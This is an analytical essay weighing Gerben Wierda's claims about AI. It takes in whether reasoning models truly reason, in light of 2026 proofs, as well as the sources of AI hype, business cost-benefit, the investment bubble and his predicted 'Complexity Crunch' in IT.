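On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science, and a computer checked it.

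A month later OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, where each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If P ≠ NP, as almost everyone assumes, the conjecture holds that no efficient method can reliably distinguish a puzzle in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from one in which hardly any can. This proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof.

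Wierda does not appear to have published a response to either result. Both are consistent with his label "wide AI", since a system can prove theorems and still lack general intelligence. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that these models do not reason, because most people who heard it in early 2025 would have taken it to mean that the models could not produce such results.

The best reply he could make starts with the checking. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model guesses each correctly one time in ten. If only the finished proof is checked, the model needs about $10^{100}$ attempts, which is hopeless. If every step is checked, it needs about 10 guesses per step, or 1,000 in all. A mediocre guesser with a perfect checker can therefore produce what looks like brilliant reasoning, even though the logic is in the checker. The amount of work on Navier–Stokes also fits this explanation,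 because 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do as much as one agent working continuously for a century.

This accounts for less than it seems to. A checker like Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but an endless number of valid steps lead nowhere, and only the model's guesses can favour those that lead to the theorem. Nor do all the results fit. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in a single attempt. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it had reasoned as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean. (What OpenAI released was a rewritten summary of the model's intermediate text, so outsiders can't examine the original.)

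### Whether the intermediate text causes the answer

Research into that intermediate text is the strongest evidence Wierda could cite. If the text were reasoning, wrong steps should lead to wrong answers. Kambhampati's group replaced correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. When they trained a model only on correct text, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. In the study of open models in which many thinking steps had little causal effect, deleting half of them barely hurt the results.

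Kambhampati's working hypothesis is close to Wierda's explanation. He thinks a reasoning model does "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is nearer to pattern matching. In his view, the intermediate text adds material to the context that makes a good answer more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. This would explain the models' success in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so give the model many examples of successful steps.

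None of this rules out reasoning. A model that does well with dots still computes something at each dot, and the important steps may happen in the network's internal activity, which a reader of the text can't see. People also often reach a conclusion first and explain it afterwards.

The intermediate text also helps models solve problems. Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that without it, frontier models have a 50% success rate on problems that take about three minutes, according to the title listed in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. METR's figure for models with no limit on intermediate text is up to 27 hours. The tasks differ, so the ratio means little, but a gap that wide is hard to explain if the text doesn't help. Much of the evidence against this comes from smaller, open models, and Bubeck says that a well-known negative result from Apple was due to a training quirk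 that has since been fixed.

The Unique Games proof is also hard to describe as retrieval. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that its construction is completely new. If that counts as approximate retrieval of many small pieces, so does a good deal of human mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear case of invention, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

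### What "does not reason" still predicts

If the claim that a model "does not reason" no longer predicts which problems models will fail to solve, it must predict something else to be more than a remark about vocabulary. The clearest candidate is a difference in performance between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. A system that has learned what successful steps look like should do well where developers could check millions of steps and much worse where they couldn't, as in judging a legal strategy or a company's reorganisation. In its November 2026 report, METR found some evidence against this, since models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, but it did not report that the gap had closed.

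Another prediction is that a model relying on shortcuts should fail when someone changes a puzzle so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on visual puzzles of the ARC type by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of the intended rule. She wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust a model where they cannot check its answers. This version of the claim is useful to somebody like Wierda, who advises organisations on which systems to rely on, and the proofs do not refute it.

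A further reply sets aside the argument about reasoning and concerns who set the problems. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that models succeed because people have already done most of the work by supplying well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data. The 2026 results fit this fairly well. People had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely and explained why it mattered long before any agent worked on it, and OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts came from a list of about 4,000 problems given to its model. On this view, a general intelligence would also find the questions. This requirement is more definite than imagination and easier to test, because mathematicians can judge whether a model's own conjectures are worth pursuing.

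## Wierda's explanation of AI hype

People who call AI "hype" may mean that the models are less capable than the public believes, that businesses will find them less useful than they expect, or that investors are paying too much for the companies involved. Any one of these can be true without the others. Railways worked very well, but many people who bought railway shares in the 1840s lost their money. A poor translation program can be useful to a tourist who only wants to read a menu.

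Wierda makes the claim about capability most often and most fully. It is the subject of his 2023 talk and of his posts on wide AI and reasoning models, though he said the talk would show how impressive the models are as well as where their errors come from. He made the claim about usefulness in 2024, when he doubted that anyone would find reliable business uses for generative AI, but his argument about cheapness limits that claim.

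The claim about investment rests mainly on Wierda's comparison with tulip speculation. His commentary on Altman's chip plan is about what trillions of dollars could achieve, not whether AI shares cost too much. The recent posts he lists on his home page cover wide AI, reasoning models and several aspects of ArchiMate, but not AI investment.

### Convictions and "GPT-fever"

Wierda gives a psychological explanation for why people overrate the models. If human intelligence is mostly "mental automation", people rarely work things out afresh and instead rely on existing convictions, which is quick but rough. These convictions are as hard to change as any other automation. Wierda starts from the position of an IT adviser, who must understand his subject and then convince people whose minds work this way. The explanation fits ChatGPT well. Until recently, anyone who wrote fluently about pensions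 probably knew something about them, so readers have learned to treat fluent writing as a sign of understanding.

Wierda expected "GPT-fever" to pass once people had enough experience of the errors. That is hard to reconcile with his account of human psychology, because convictions that resist evidence should also survive a few bad answers. Perhaps experience changes them slowly, as a British driver in France eventually stops looking the wrong way at junctions. But then the forecast has no date, and continued enthusiasm could never refute it. It also assumes that the errors will continue. The models of 2026 make fewer than those of 2023, so daily users may be learning to trust them more.

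The fever has not passed if it means the use of chatbots. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. But the fever could also mean the belief that the models understand what they write. User numbers don't measure that belief, since plenty of people use a chatbot daily and think it is a clever autocomplete.

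The psychology applies to sceptics too, and Wierda includes himself, since he writes of "our intelligence" as well as the audience's. Someone who decided in 2022 that chatbots were a dead end and has explained away every success since may also be relying on mental automation. Massimiliano Simons, a scholar quoted in Maastricht University's *Why ChatGPT has generated so much hype*, noticed something similar in a campus debate about ChatGPT: "Tell me what you think about AI and I tell you who you are".

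So the theory can't show who is right. An account of why people hold a belief explains a mistake only after something else has established that it is one, and here that has to be the evidence about what the models can do. (Convictions may also be less rigid than the theory suggests. After the 2023 talk an attendee told Wierda that it had made his or her head "explode a bit", which is fast work for a conference session, though people who attend such a talk are presumably open to persuasion.)

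In *Ask Me Anything*, Jascha Bareis (2026) instead attributes the hype to a few privileged promoters and a media frenzy, which reinforce each other. He examined the companies' web pages about their chatbots, blog entries and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and articles in the New York Times. His explanation is compatible with Wierda's, because promoters need an audience that is ready to believe them. Wierda also allows for the promoters' influence. The abstract of his Iasa Global talk *Master or Servant?* describes IT as a gatekeeper between people and reality that increasingly shapes what they believe.

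Wierda and Bareis differ on what would end the hype. In Wierda's account, it fades as users see more errors, whatever the companies say. If Bareis is right, it could continue no matter how many errors users see, then collapse when the promoters lose their money or the newspapers lose interest.

### Cheap without being good

Wierda's doubt about business uses can be set out as an argument:

1. Generative AI makes errors that nobody can fully prevent.
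2. Businesses can only use systems that are reliable.
3. Therefore businesses will find few uses for generative AI.

Wierda himself weakens premise 2 with a point from Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Merchant's point is that generative AI can disrupt work by being cheap, even if it isn't good, as the early textile machines did. According to a passage about the Luddites quoted by Willison (2023), many people hoped consumers or the government would reject the badly made stockings of the time, but "social norms adjusted."

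Wierda has experienced this himself. Someone used generative AI to turn one of his posts into a podcast, for which Wierda coined the word "AI-slopcast". No broadcaster would have paid people to make a programme about that post, but generative AI allowed someone to make one at almost no cost.

A simple inequality, which is not Wierda's, shows how far the point about cheapness reaches. Using a model for a task pays if

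$$s > c + e \cdot d$$

where $s$ is what it saves, $c$ is the cost of checking its work, $e$ is the chance that an error slips through, and $d$ is the damage an error does. Suppose a model saves 20 euros on a product description, checking costs 3 euros, and one description in ten has a mistake that costs 30 euros to put right. The cost is then 6 euros and the saving 20. With the same error rate in the calculation of someone's pension, where a mistake might cost 5,000 euros, the cost is 503 euros. The model would need to get its error rate below about one in 300 before anyone should use it for that.

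Wierda's doubt therefore still applies to work like that of his own employer, a pension manager, but not to business in general. The inequality also explains why having 1.2 billion users does not show that the models are reliable. People can sensibly use an unreliable system where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Some will also use it where mistakes do serious harm, because they haven't noticed any yet.

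Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who coined the term "disruptive innovation", had a similar idea, but Merchant's machines disrupt by staying cheap, whereas Christensen's also get better. Snow, in *The Innovation Adopter's Dilemma*, quotes him as defining disruptive technologies by their worse performance, "at least in the near-term", and adds that they are typically cheaper. A passage reproduced by Willison (2025) compares asking an LLM for precise information retrieval to asking whether an Apple II, a home computer of the 1970s, could match the uptime of a mainframe. It could not, but twenty years later a bank might run on PCs. The fall in error rates since 2024 looks more like Christensen's version of disruption.

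### Measured effects on work

In 2025 the evidence from companies seemed to favour Wierda. *The AI bubble will burst* (van Gerven, 2025) describes an MIT study of some 300 corporate AI projects, worth a total of 30 to 40 billion dollars. The media summarised the study as showing that the vast majority of such projects fail. But big IT projects often failed before ChatGPT too, and without their usual failure rate for comparison, we cannot tell how far the models are to blame.

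AI's effect on employment depends on how a company uses it. Stanford economists found in 2025 that employment had declined among early-career workers where AI automates work, but not where it mostly assists them. This fits the point about cheapness. A senior colleague usually checks a beginner's work anyway, so an employer who replaces the beginner with a model pays little extra for checking.

None of these job losses shows that the models did the work well, and some may not show that they did it at all. Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, argues in the podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) that bosses are using the technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers. A manager who wants lower wages only needs staff to believe that a machine could replace them. If he is right, belief in the hype itself affects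 work, and a company's statement that AI caused a layoff is weak evidence of what AI can do.

### Tulips and share prices

People were making the tulip comparison within months of ChatGPT's launch. Lall (2023), in *The AI bubble is like the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s*, recalls that a single Viceroy tulip bulb was listed at 3,000 to 4,200 guilders, at least ten times a skilled craftsman's annual earnings. Buyers paid that much because they expected to sell for more.

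The comparison is a fair description of how speculators behave. Even Altman said in 2025 that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", as van Gerven reports. But the comparison describes the asset poorly, because a tulip bulb earns nothing beyond what the next buyer will pay for it or its offshoots, while AI companies have paying customers. IMD's *AI bubble or real shift* (2026), an account of a panel at the Swiss business school, draws the same contrast with the dot-com bubble, noting that this time "real money is changing hands".

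It may not be enough money. The panel started from an estimate that the $400 billion invested in AI over the previous two years would need to bring in $2 trillion of revenue by 2030. Spread over five years, that is $400 billion a year. If OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users paid all of it, each would pay about $330 a year, but many use the free version. Businesses would have to pay most of it, so the claim about investment depends partly on the claim about usefulness. Companies have kept investing since the panel met, so the required revenue has presumably grown.

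Investors did become less excited in the autumn of 2026, and AI shares fell in October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. None of these worries is about whether the models work, and only the one about returns has much to do with how useful AI is.

A share price can fall a long way without any bad news about the technology. In the simplest textbook model, a share is worth

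$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

where $D$ is next year's dividend, $r$ is the yearly return that investors demand, and $g$ is the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With $r$ at 8% and $g$ at 5%, the share is worth 33 times its dividend. If investors get nervous and demand 9%, it is worth 25 times its dividend. One percentage point has taken off a quarter of the price, with the same product and the same expected sales. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value after the dot-com boom, and online shopping carried on growing.

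The fall gives some support to the claim about investment, because many people who bought in October evidently paid more than the shares now sell for. But prices could recover, and a fall over two months does not show whether the earlier price or the later one was mistaken. The fall does not support Wierda's claim about capability, just as the rise in the same shares before October did not refute it.

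### The Complexity Crunch

Wierda expects computing to reach a "Complexity Crunch" rather than the technological singularity some people expect, in which machines improve themselves so quickly that humans can no longer keep up. IT performs reliably but is brittle, because a small change in one place can break whatever depends on it. The more systems an organisation connects, the harder each becomes to change.

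Some arithmetic (again not his) shows why this might get worse with size. Ten systems can have at most 45 connections between pairs, but a hundred can have 4,950. Real organisations have far fewer connections than the maximum, but still enough that The Architect Elevator, a site about IT architecture, compares corporate IT to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder normally increases.

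In *Can We Break Through the Inertia that Plagues IT-Change?*, Wierda illustrates the problem with a project that a colleague he calls Sam saw from the inside. In 1999 a large organisation began replacing a system it shared with a partner. The developers assumed they could rebuild what the old system did and then add to it. But one big branch had been typing team names into a field meant for something else and using them to produce its management reports. The developers didn't know this, so the new system could not produce the reports.

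A worse fault was that the design combined a database, which undoes a half-finished change when something goes wrong, with a file system, which does not. After a minor failure, the two no longer matched, and staff needed up to eight hours to repair the data by hand.

In 2006 four architects wrote that the system was "so broken that repair is indistinguishable from starting over." By the time their assessment reached the supervisory board, it had become a claim that the system could be repaired. The organisation gave up in 2014, after spending 100 million euros by its own account. The story is a good illustration of how convictions can survive contrary evidence.

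The story is weaker as evidence for a Complexity Crunch. Wierda heard it from a direct witness, but he warns that memory is unreliable and concedes that one such story proves little, though he has heard others like it. The project also had a bad design, and its managers threatened people who said so. These problems would have made it fail even in a much simpler landscape. To show that change is unavoidably slowing down everywhere, he would need measurements of how long comparable changes took in, say, 1995 and 2025.

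AI could hasten the crunch or ease it. In IT Brief New Zealand's *System complexity stories*, the consultancy Thoughtworks warns that AI-assisted coding is making software more complex, which brings the crunch closer. On the other hand, by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot explained that the work suits AI agents because they can automatically check each result against the original.

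That is close to what the developers in Sam's story were trying to do, and a model might now do it in weeks. It would still have missed the team names, because nothing in the old program showed what the branch was using that field for, and somebody had to ask. So AI may remove much of the slowness that comes from the code, but leave the part that comes from what people have quietly built around it.

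The weakest part of the forecast is the claim that the crunch will come "instead" of a singularity. A singularity, if one comes, would start in a few laboratories that build their systems from scratch and can discard them. The crunch happens in banks, courts and pension funds that can't switch off their forty years of software. Models could improve very quickly in the laboratories while these institutions struggle to install them, and a slow pension fund would not hold up the laboratories unless they needed its money.
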